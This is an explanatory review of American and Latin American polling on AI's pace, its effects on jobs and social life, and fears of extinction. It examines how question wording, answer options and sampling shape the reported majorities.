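# Public views on the pace and disruption of AI, as distinct from catastrophic risk

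## What is being distinguished, and what would count as a separate dimension

Pollsters ask the public about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI), its effects on work and social life, and the possibility that it could kill large numbers of people or end humanity. The answers might all express one general unease about AI. They might also express several attitudes that people hold in different combinations, in which case majority support for one would be weak evidence of support for another. Most of the evidence is American. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28.3% presented research on the United States, about three times the share of the next country, Germany.

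The question became practical in 2023, when an open letter in March called on AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected that the real problem was immediate harms, which are those AI is already said to cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. According to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), these critics regard talk of extinction as speculative, convenient for technology companies, and a distraction from harms that researchers have documented.

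By 2026 the argument had turned to how fast AI should develop. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one because he fears that China would gain an advantage. We can't tell from a poll majority for "too fast" whether respondents are thinking of extinction, their jobs, or neither, though the majority seems to support the slowdown.

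### Three attitudes

A pace preference is a person's view of how fast AI should develop, whatever the reason for it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a typical question in a September 2026 poll: is AI technology in the United States developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*)?

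Disruption concern is worry about job loss, economic upheaval or damage to social life caused by AI. It is narrower than concern about immediate harms, which also includes bias and misinformation. The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling and research institute, asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Respondents could also answer "not much difference" or "not sure".

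Catastrophic concern is worry that AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The polling company YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

A person can hold any of these views without the others. Someone may want slower change only so that workers can retrain and schools can adapt, and give no thought to extinction. Someone else may fear extinction but oppose a slowdown because they think a less careful country would then develop advanced AI first. A person can also, without contradiction, expect AI to create plenty of new jobs and see a real chance that people lose control of it. And some may want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to either worry, such as the environmental harm from data centers.

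Real respondents vary at least this much. The Los Angeles Times quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, who fears that people who overuse AI will become lazy and lose personal connections. She is concerned about disruption, yet she adds that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own, and then brings up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. His quotation doesn't show whether he holds both worries or has one worry and a film that comes to mind when a reporter mentions AI.

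Researchers sometimes treat these concerns as one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, measures perceived risk with a four-item scale: AI will cause widespread unemployment, AI decision-making will make people lose control over their lives, parties will use AI to manipulate voters, and unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Combining these items is reasonable in a study meant to test whether opinions on military AI follow opinions on AI in general, but a respondent who fears only for jobs can get the same score as one who fears only for humanity's survival.

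### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

The three example questions above differ in the kind of answer they ask for, as well as in subject. Pew asked people for a prediction about jobs, while YouGov asked how concerned they were about extinction. If more people expect job losses than are concerned about extinction, part of the gap could come from the type of question. A pollster can ask how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how much the respondent worries about it, or how high a priority it should have, and the answers to these four questions may differ.

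Some survey questions don't separate how likely people think an outcome is from how bad they think it would be. A respondent can tell YouGov that she is very concerned about the possibility of human extinction because she thinks it is probable, or because she thinks it is improbable but would be extremely bad.

Hoes and Gilardi had the same problem with their own questionnaire. In their first study, in February 2024, they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. They later suspected that the answers mixed likelihood with impact, so in later studies they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Among 4,800 Americans in June 2024, existential risks scored clearly lower than immediate risks on likelihood but about the same on impact. The impact question probably measured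 how big a deal each outcome would be more than how bad it would be, since respondents gave AI's benefits a similar score. That would explain why existential risks didn't score higher on impact, even though extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program.

Worry is also distinct from perceived risk. In *Worry and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) argued that judging a risk is more intellectual and worrying is more emotional. He found the two only weakly correlated, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. His study was not about AI and predates the present debate by decades, but it gives a reason not to infer distress from a high probability estimate, or a low estimate from calm.

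AI experts also rank risks differently when asked about concern than when asked about severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts chose the risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Some of that gap may come from the study's method, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list.

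The widest gap recorded here is between how likely people think extinction from AI is and how much priority they give AI as an issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. "Don't care" overstates this result, because a voter limited to two issues may choose prices and health care and still care a good deal about extinction.

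Poll results on priorities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, respondents rated the importance of each goal for government separately, so they could call every goal very important. Large majorities gave that rating to both keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The Argument's question required respondents to choose, so it is the only one of the two that measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

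A few researchers put more than one of these questions to the same people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University book talk in March 2026, asking separately about the size of the existential risk and the priority of reducing it. Putting the answers in context required different benchmarks: a survey of AI researchers for probability, and polls of the public and of students for priority.

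### Four tests

Two attitudes are separate dimensions if they vary from person to person at least partly independently of each other. Two concerns about AI can therefore be correlated and still be separate, just as height and weight are separate measurements even though taller people tend to be heavier. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether two concerns are separate: people rate them at different levels, answers about them correlate imperfectly, they are associated with different groups or policy views, or an experiment changes one without changing the other.

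Different levels of worry are the easiest evidence of separate dimensions to find, but also the weakest. If 70 people in 100 worry about jobs and 30 worry about extinction, those totals are consistent with very different populations.

| People out of 100 | Same people | Unrelated worries | Rival worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about both | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Worry about jobs only | 40 | 49 | 70 |
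| Worry about extinction only | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Worry about neither | 30 | 21 | 0 |

In the "same people" column, everyone who fears extinction also fears for jobs. A single attitude could produce this pattern if people differ only in how alarmed they are about AI and it takes more alarm to say yes to extinction than to job loss. In the "unrelated worries" column, people who fear for jobs are no more or less likely than others to fear extinction. In the "rival worries" column, nobody has both worries. All three populations produce the same totals, 70 and 30, so a reader cannot tell them apart from a poll that publishes only those totals. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) makes the general point that averages over a population hide subgroups who combine the same worries in different ways.

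Correlations are more informative because they require both answers from the same person. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means the two answers have no linear relation and +1 means they have a perfect positive one. The "rival worries" column gives −1 and the "unrelated worries" column gives 0. The "same people" column gives only 0.43, because that is the highest correlation two yes-or-no questions can have when their totals are 70 and 30. A modest correlation can therefore come from a single attitude and two questions of unequal difficulty.

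Careless or inconsistent answering lowers correlations further. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B),

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If both questions have a reliability of 0.6, two perfectly matched attitudes will show a correlation of 0.6. "Imperfectly correlated" is therefore a low bar, and nearly any pair of survey questions clears it. Researchers get further with several questions on each concern and factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying attitudes that would explain the correlations among many answers.

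If two concerns are separate, they should also be held by different people or go with different demands. Fear for jobs might go with support for retraining, and fear of extinction with support for a halt to the most advanced systems. YouGov (2026) found in May that older Americans were the most likely to say AI is moving too fast, whereas younger ones worried more about losing jobs that they and their families depend on. This seems to show two attitudes held by different age groups, but the inference is fragile. By September, the AP-NORC poll found the opposite age pattern on pace, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. The two polls differ in their samples as well as their dates, so it is hard to say whether opinion changed or one of the patterns was never reliable.

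An experiment gives the most direct evidence of whether the two concerns are separate. A researcher randomly assigns people to read about, say, extinction or nothing in particular, then measures concern about catastrophe and concern about disruption in both groups. If only concern about catastrophe rises, one concern can at least change without the other. However, a small study may miss a change in concern about disruption. This kind of experiment also measures only how a few headlines affect the average, so it does not show whether the people who already feared extinction were the same people who feared for their jobs.

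### Samples and margins of error

How much any of these tests can show depends on who answered. The AP-NORC poll used a probability-based panel, which is recruited by random selection from the population, usually from lists of home addresses or telephone numbers. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, any adult living in the United States can join its large opt-in panel; YouGov invites members who together resemble the population, then weights their answers to correct any remaining mismatch. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited volunteers, through the online platform Prolific.

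Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type with 28 figures from government surveys and records in 2021. The probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error apparently came from people who answer yes regardless of the question. On average, 8% of adults in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the panels. Such respondents can do particular damage to the correlation test because they count as worried about both jobs and extinction, and enough of them will make two separate concerns look like one.

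The margin of sampling error is the range within which a poll's figure would probably fall if the pollster had interviewed everybody. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of 58% approval with a margin of 3 points, which means the true figure lies between 55% and 61% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Margins are much larger for small subgroups. In a sample of 1,000 with a margin of about 3 points, a subgroup of 200 has a margin of 6.9 points, so many of the age and party differences that pollsters report could be due to sampling error.

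According to AAPOR, the margin of error strictly applies only to probability-based samples, though YouGov also publishes one for its opt-in surveys. It leaves out errors from misunderstood questions and from people who decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real error at closer to double the stated margin. A poor sample distorts experimental results less than single percentages, because random assignment spreads careless respondents about evenly across the groups, where they tend to weaken an effect and seldom create one.

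## Poll questions about the speed of AI

Between February and September 2026, pollsters asked four national samples of Americans whether AI was developing too fast, and a clear majority of each said it was. Pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving faster than people expected, whether it should slow down or stop, and whether companies should prefer speed or care. These questions measure different things, though news reports sometimes treat all the answers as evidence that the public wants a slowdown. Some of the wordings also include a reason to answer one way.

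### Too fast, too slow or about right

The latest of the four polls, by AP-NORC, ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to Labow, NORC questioned 2,140 adults from its probability-based AmeriSpeak panel online and by telephone, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Even if the real error were twice the stated margin, most Americans would still think AI is developing too fast.

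That spring, YouGov asked Americans two versions of the question in its regular poll for The Economist. On 9 to 11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% at the right pace and 2% too slowly. From 29 May to 1 June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked another 1,604, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" 65% said too quickly, 22% about the right pace and 1% too slowly. Both polls had a stated margin of error of 3.5 points. YouGov (2026) says the earlier sample came from its opt-in panel.

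The drop from 71% to 65% in three weeks is slightly larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, but a change in the answer options probably explains it better than a softening of opinion. Respondents in the later poll could say "don't know", and 12% did, while the results of the earlier poll list no such answer. If nobody changed their mind between the two polls, the 12% who said "don't know" in June would, without that option, have split into about 6% for "too fast", 5% for "the right pace" and 1% for "too slowly". YouGov calls the earlier question "similar" in *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) and does not claim that opinion had moved.

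Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, also shows a large undecided group. The table compares the four polls, and its last column excludes respondents who gave no view.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
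| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none listed | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

In three of the four polls, 63% to 65% of people say "too fast", but that agreement is partly a coincidence. Many people were undecided in the Pew poll and the later YouGov poll, while almost nobody was undecided in the AP-NORC poll. Among people with a view, the majority who say "too fast" is smallest in the AP-NORC poll.

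Most of the difference between AP-NORC and the early May YouGov poll is in the "too slow" answers. In both polls, 27% were content with the current pace, but 8% of AP-NORC's respondents thought development was too slow, compared with 2% of YouGov's. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, whereas YouGov mentioned no country. This might explain the gap, since someone who wants America to stay ahead of China could think that AI in general is advancing quickly but American AI is advancing too slowly. However, the polls also used different kinds of panel and took place four months apart.

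Earlier questions in a survey can also influence an answer. In the 9–11 May poll, the pace question was the first about AI and came right after one on affirmative action. In the next poll, YouGov had just asked respondents whether they thought AI could reason better or worse than humans, which might have brought very capable machines to mind. If it did, the effect was small, since 71% of people with a view said "too fast" in the first poll and 74% in the second.

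None of these questions includes a reason for wanting AI to slow down. "Too fast" implies a comparison with something, such as how quickly Congress passes laws, schools adapt, engineers learn to control the systems, or respondents can learn new software. Respondents have to choose the comparison themselves, and nobody records their choice. Journalists then tend to supply one too. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* presents the 71% as worry about "whether governments, regulators and society in general can realistically keep pace". Many respondents may well have meant that, but YouGov didn't mention governments or regulators in its question about pace.

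Leaving the reason open suits a measure of pace preference, but it makes the result nearly useless as evidence of any particular fear.

### Faster than expected

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked American adults whether the pace of AI development was "moving faster than you expected", not as fast, or about as fast. Of those interviewed, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The first result often appears next to YouGov's 71%. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The sample is probability-based, since live interviewers called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers.

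This question measures surprise, which depends on what a person used to believe. An enthusiast who thought useful AI was decades away can happily answer "faster than expected", while someone who dreads rapid progress but has predicted it for years would answer "about as fast". In the same poll, 80% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so at least 29% were concerned but did not say that it was moving faster than they expected.

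Some respondents probably had no earlier expectation to compare with. Nineteen percent told Quinnipiac that they knew hardly anything about AI, yet only 4% did not answer the question about its pace. People who had never formed a forecast may have chosen "faster than expected" to say that AI is moving fast, or that they dislike it.

Surprise is also a poor guide to how the public's preferred pace changes over time. If AI keeps advancing quickly and people get used to it, fewer will be surprised, even if just as many or more want it to slow down.

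Press reports have blurred the difference between the two questions. TechRadar's summary gives the 71% and the 51% in a single line without naming a pollster for either, and credits the 51% to Quinnipiac only further down. Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026) attributes both figures to YouGov, and credits Quinnipiac with a figure on job losses that TechRadar attributes to YouGov. The 51% is easy to misattribute because YouGov's May poll has a different 51%, the share of respondents who were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society (YouGov, *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development is moving too fast*, 2026).

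Quinnipiac and YouGov questioned different people, about seven weeks apart, one by telephone and the other through an online panel. Because of the misattribution, a reader of Çelebi's article would assume that the same people answered both questions, and might conclude that most of those who think AI is moving too fast are simply people it has taken by surprise.

### Slow down or stop

People who think AI is developing too fast may still not want anyone to intervene. They may think a slowdown is impossible, or that the government would manage it badly. Some pollsters therefore ask respondents what should happen.

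YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16 to 18 September 2026, a week before the AP-NORC poll. It weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and the margin of error was 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few Americans want AI stopped completely, and the most common preference is to slow it down. CBS attributes the reluctance to stop AI to beliefs that it can bring medical and scientific discoveries and that the country needs it to compete.

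CBS News reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, which is in tension with the wish for a slowdown. Both wishes can be met if the two countries slow down together, or if America is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. Otherwise, people who want both will have to give up one, and separate questions about each don't show which. The CBS result is therefore good evidence against public support for a permanent halt to AI, but weaker evidence that the public would back a slowdown that only American companies observed.

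The best evidence on how much slower people want AI to go comes from a single sample that answered two differently worded questions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, surveyed 1,053 people through online panels on 3 May, apparently before the 2024 election, since it weighted the sample by the results of the 2020 one. It asked whether progress in AI should be going faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. It also asked the same people whether they agreed that "it would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed", and 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure.

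At least 33% of the sample, then, chose "slower" without agreeing that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. This is partly because AIPI's question offered no middle option between faster and slower. In the four polls of 2026, between 19% and 27% of respondents thought the pace of AI was about right. People with that view had to choose one or the other in AIPI's question, and many probably chose "slower". Others may have wanted only a small slowdown, which is a real preference about pace but not support for a six-month pause.

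The 50% has problems too. AIPI's statement combines stopping and slowing, which respondents to the CBS poll seem to regard very differently, so someone who wants a slowdown but opposes a halt has no obviously correct answer. The format also favours agreement, because opt-in samples include people who habitually say yes. Still, both questions went to the same people on the same day, so changes in opinion and differences between panels can't explain the gap. Anyone who quotes 83% as the share of Americans who want AI slowed is counting many people with only a mild preference.

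Poll questions about a pause often include a condition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a national survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published the open letter of March 2023. The firm recruited respondents by text message and from a panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and asked about a pause until safety is proven. Respondents who have never thought of AI as dangerous learn from this wording that nobody has shown it to be safe.

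A respondent can also want AI to be safe before development continues without having any view on speed. Most people want companies to test a new drug before pharmacies sell it, however quickly or slowly chemists developed it. Support for a pause until AI is safe therefore mixes a preference about pace with a view about the burden of proof, and perhaps with catastrophic concern. The question is a fair way to find out whether people accept a particular policy, but researchers who use the answers to show that pace preference and catastrophic concern go together will partly be measuring the effect of their own wording.

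### Speed against care

Other pollsters ask people to weigh speed against something they value. In May 2025, a Harris poll for the news site Axios asked people to choose between developing AI slowly to get it right and developing it quickly at the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% chose the slow option and 23% the fast one. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that the survey covered 2,123 adults and quotes the slow option, which was that businesses should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time".

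The answers pair slow work with success and fast work with mistakes, so respondents could not choose fast work that turns out well or slow work that goes wrong anyway. Someone who thinks AI is moving at a good pace could easily choose the slow answer because they dislike mistakes. The 77% mostly measures how much people care about quality when they accept that it takes time.

"Mistakes" could also mean anything from a chatbot inventing a court case to a system escaping human control. So although the Harris question gives a reason for going slowly, the answers don't show whether people had disruption, catastrophe or ordinary bad products in mind. The question is also about how businesses should work rather than the technology as a whole. AURN's headline presents the result as a judgment that AI is advancing too quickly, which the quoted answer does not address.

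Fox News posed a fairer trade-off in December 2025 by giving a reason for each side. Its two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, surveyed 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file, most of them by telephone. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and about 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

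The Fox poll bears on the conflict that the CBS poll left open. Most Americans want their country to develop AI faster when pollsters ask about China separately, but most voters choose being careful over staying ahead when a question makes them pick between the two. The comparison is loose, because the Fox poll came nine months earlier and included only registered voters. "Careful" also sounds milder than "slow", and voters could hope that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway. But the result suggests that wanting to beat China would not by itself overturn the majority for caution.

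In every question with only two answers, more people favoured speed than in the questions with three or four. Support for speed was 17% in AIPI's forced choice, about 20% in the Fox poll and 23% in the Harris poll, while at most 8% in the 2026 polls said that AI was developing too slowly. The simplest explanation is that when people who are content with the present pace have no answer that fits their view, most choose caution and some choose speed. Forced choices therefore make the public look more polarised on pace, and keener on a slowdown, than it is.

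The public also disagrees about who should enforce caution. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, and about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job and 21% the Republicans. A politician who proposes a specific slowdown can't count on support from the whole "too fast" majority, because some of them will object to whoever is put in charge.

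### Comparing 2023 with 2026

A majority of American voters already wanted slower AI development in 2023. That year, the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,001 American voters. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% of Americans said that AI development was too fast.

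These figures don't show a reliable trend, because the direction of the change depends on which earlier survey is used. The share who object to AI's speed in AP-NORC's survey, 64%, is 15 points higher than in the AIMS survey but 8 points lower than in the AI Policy Institute's. The two earlier surveys, both from 2023, differ by 23 points, which is more than either apparent change. Most of that gap is probably due to the questions. AIMS respondents judged the current speed, while the AI Policy Institute asked voters what they wanted to happen.

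The samples differ as well. The institute's 72% comes from a YouGov poll of voters, and Vox notes that 73% of them were white and that most had no college degree. AP-NORC's 64% comes from adults in general, drawn from a probability-based panel. A researcher could reweight the samples to resemble each other, but one question would still be about slowing AI down and the other about whether it is too fast. Even small changes can make polls hard to compare. Two YouGov polls conducted for the same client three weeks apart in spring 2026 differed by 6 points, and the second used a new wording and a "don't know" option.

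To measure a trend, a pollster has to ask the same question, with the same answer choices, of samples recruited in the same way. Pollsters have done this for other questions about AI. Quinnipiac University asked people in April 2025 and March 2026 whether they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and the share who said yes rose from 37% to 51%. Fox News reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

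The Fox result makes it more likely that objections to the speed of AI have also grown since 2023, because people who become more worried about a technology often want less of it, or want it later. It doesn't measure how much they have grown. Even if the AIMS and AP-NORC figures reflect a real rise, some of the 15 points comes from the change of question and panel, and the polls give no way to tell how much.

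## Poll questions about jobs and social disruption

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans said AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both figures measure concern about disruption, which pollsters ask about at several levels: the respondent's own job, the household, the number of jobs in the country, and social life. Answers differ so much between levels that a figure for "worry about AI and jobs" means little unless we know whose jobs the question was about.

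The table gives one question for each level. Quinnipiac University (2026) publishes its exact wording alongside earlier results. The household question comes from an Ipsos poll reported in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The poll's sample size comes from *Majority of Americans Say AI Could Cost a Household Member Their Job*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs in the country, and Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether people will become less able to do things for themselves.

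| Level | Question | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own job | "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?" (Quinnipiac University) | 800 employed adults, 19–23 March 2026 | 10% very concerned, 20% somewhat |
| Household | Do you fear that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? (paraphrased from Reuters) | 4,531 adults, 3–8 June 2026 | 53% yes |
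| Jobs in the country | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the U.S. "over the next 20 years"? (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure |
| Social life | How concerned are you for society that "people's ability to do things on their own will get worse" because of AI? (Pew Research Center) | Adults on Pew's American Trends Panel, 9–15 June 2025 | 24% extremely concerned, 27% very, 31% somewhat |

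The household figure is higher than the own-job figure partly because the household question also counts people who fear only for the job of a partner or grown-up child. If people had a 30% chance of fearing for any one job, and their fears for two jobs in the same household were unrelated, 51% would fear for at least one of them. Real households don't fit this example exactly, because many have one worker or none and couples often depend on the same local employers. Still, the household figure could reach 53% without people being more pessimistic about their relatives' jobs than about their own.

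Gallup's result for people's own jobs is similar to Quinnipiac's. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In 2023, Gallup asked workers whether they were worried about each of several things happening to them personally "in the near future", and 22% worried about technology, 31% about a cut in benefits and 24% about a cut in wages (Gallup, 2023). The question doesn't mention AI, so the results include workers who are worried about other technology, such as conveyor belts.

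The 27% probably comes from Gallup's (2026) telephone poll of 507 workers in August 2026. With samples of that size, seven points is close to the largest rise that chance alone would usually produce. But Quinnipiac found a rise from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026, which makes a real increase more likely.

### The gap between personal and economy-wide worry

Quinnipiac's results show the widest gap between expectations for the job market and concern about one's own job. The 70% who expect fewer job opportunities include retired people and students, while only people with jobs were asked about their own. This explains little of the gap, since 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities. Roughly four in ten workers, at least, must therefore expect AI to reduce job opportunities without being concerned about their own jobs.

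Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, suggests that people are readier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out themselves. YouGov has noticed the same pattern on many other subjects, with Americans tending to be more positive about their own lives than about other Americans' lives. Some workers are probably too confident about their own jobs.

However, the two answers can both be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everybody could correctly predict fewer jobs, and nine workers in ten could correctly predict that they would keep theirs. A shortage of opportunities also hurts jobseekers before it hurts people with jobs, so questions about respondents' current jobs leave out some of the people with the strongest personal reasons to worry. Quinnipiac didn't ask jobseekers about their own prospects, but 81% of its respondents born between 1997 and 2008, many of whom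 are starting their careers, expected fewer opportunities. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, unemployed workers were more likely than others to feel that AI was already harming their line of work.

People with little personal stake also expect job losses. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans aged 65 and over think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49. The gap is smaller than one would expect if people were mainly thinking of their own jobs.

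Quinnipiac also asked respondents to predict what would happen to the job market, but asked how concerned they were about their own jobs. A worker who expects AI to replace her in ten years but plans to retire in five would predict fewer jobs and feel no concern about her own.

When pollsters ask more similar questions about personal and economic effects, the gap is narrower. In The Economist/YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 35% of Americans surveyed expected AI to affect them negatively and 41% expected it to affect the economy negatively. The gap in positive expectations was much larger, with 37% expecting a positive effect on themselves and 17% on the economy.

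An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 found a similarly modest gap. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI is bad for society and 49% said it is bad for them personally. These questions cover AI's effects in general, so the gap for jobs may be wider. But some of Quinnipiac's 40-point gap probably comes from comparing what people predict with what they worry about.

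Poll questions about AI's effect on "the economy" are a poor substitute for questions about "jobs". *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of over 7,300 adults by the polling company CivicScience, in which people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. Someone with that view could call AI's effect on the economy positive or negative, depending on whether they were thinking of growth or employment.

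In a September 2026 CBS News poll, more workers expected AI to make their own job easier than harder, yet they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall. These expectations are compatible and need not reflect optimism about oneself. If AI lets an accountant finish a tax return in half the time, her work gets easier and her firm may need fewer accountants. A person can welcome the tool while fearing what an employer will do with it.

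Americans have become more worried about AI's effect both on jobs in general and on their own jobs. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose by nine points. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Each pollster kept its wording the same, so the increases don't come from changes to the questions.

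### Surveys that don't say whose job

Many widely quoted figures come from questions about job loss in general. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a poll for Reuters in which 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Davis's *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (2025) reports that 4,446 adults answered online over six days in August 2025.

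The Ipsos figure happens to match Pew's 71%, but the questions have little in common. Pew's respondents could expect fewer jobs and be content with that, perhaps because they hope for shorter working lives. The Ipsos question describes an outcome that is bad by definition, since "too many" means more than there should be. The Ipsos result is good evidence that most Americans would dislike this outcome, but weaker evidence that they expect it.

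In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would eliminate many jobs. That wording is closer to a prediction, although "high risk" still mixes likelihood with severity.

The largest survey comes from Anthropic (2026), which has an obvious interest in the subject because it sells its AI system, Claude, to businesses as a tool for their employees. It also promotes its own economic policy proposals alongside the results. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over through its opt-in panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and 64% were worried about job loss. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so the 64% includes people who were only somewhat worried.

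A likely reason Anthropic's figure is so much higher than Quinnipiac's 30% for own jobs is that Anthropic describes the fear as one that AI "will displace jobs", which can mean anyone's. The low threshold doesn't explain the gap, because Quinnipiac also counted people who were only somewhat concerned. Anthropic's result is close to other pollsters' economy-wide figures, so the company's interest doesn't seem to have distorted it much.

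Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may build skills and reveal the technology's limits, though it allows for other explanations. Its suggestion deserves caution because Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if using it eased people's worries. People who already feel secure, or who like new technology, are also more likely to start using AI, and a single survey can't tell these explanations apart.

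### A change of wording in Latin America

*Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines fear of losing work to AI and robots in 16 Latin American countries. It uses 48,403 responses from the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 waves of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, and finds that fear peaked in 2018, although the question changed with each wave.

| Year | Statement, in paraphrase | Agreed or strongly agreed |
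|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will eliminate more jobs than they create | about 74–79% |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's | about 84% |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within 10 years | about 42–48% |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within 10 years | about 45–49% |

The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their circumstances and political attitudes. Each range runs from the lowest group's figure to the highest, so the figure for the whole sample lies within it.

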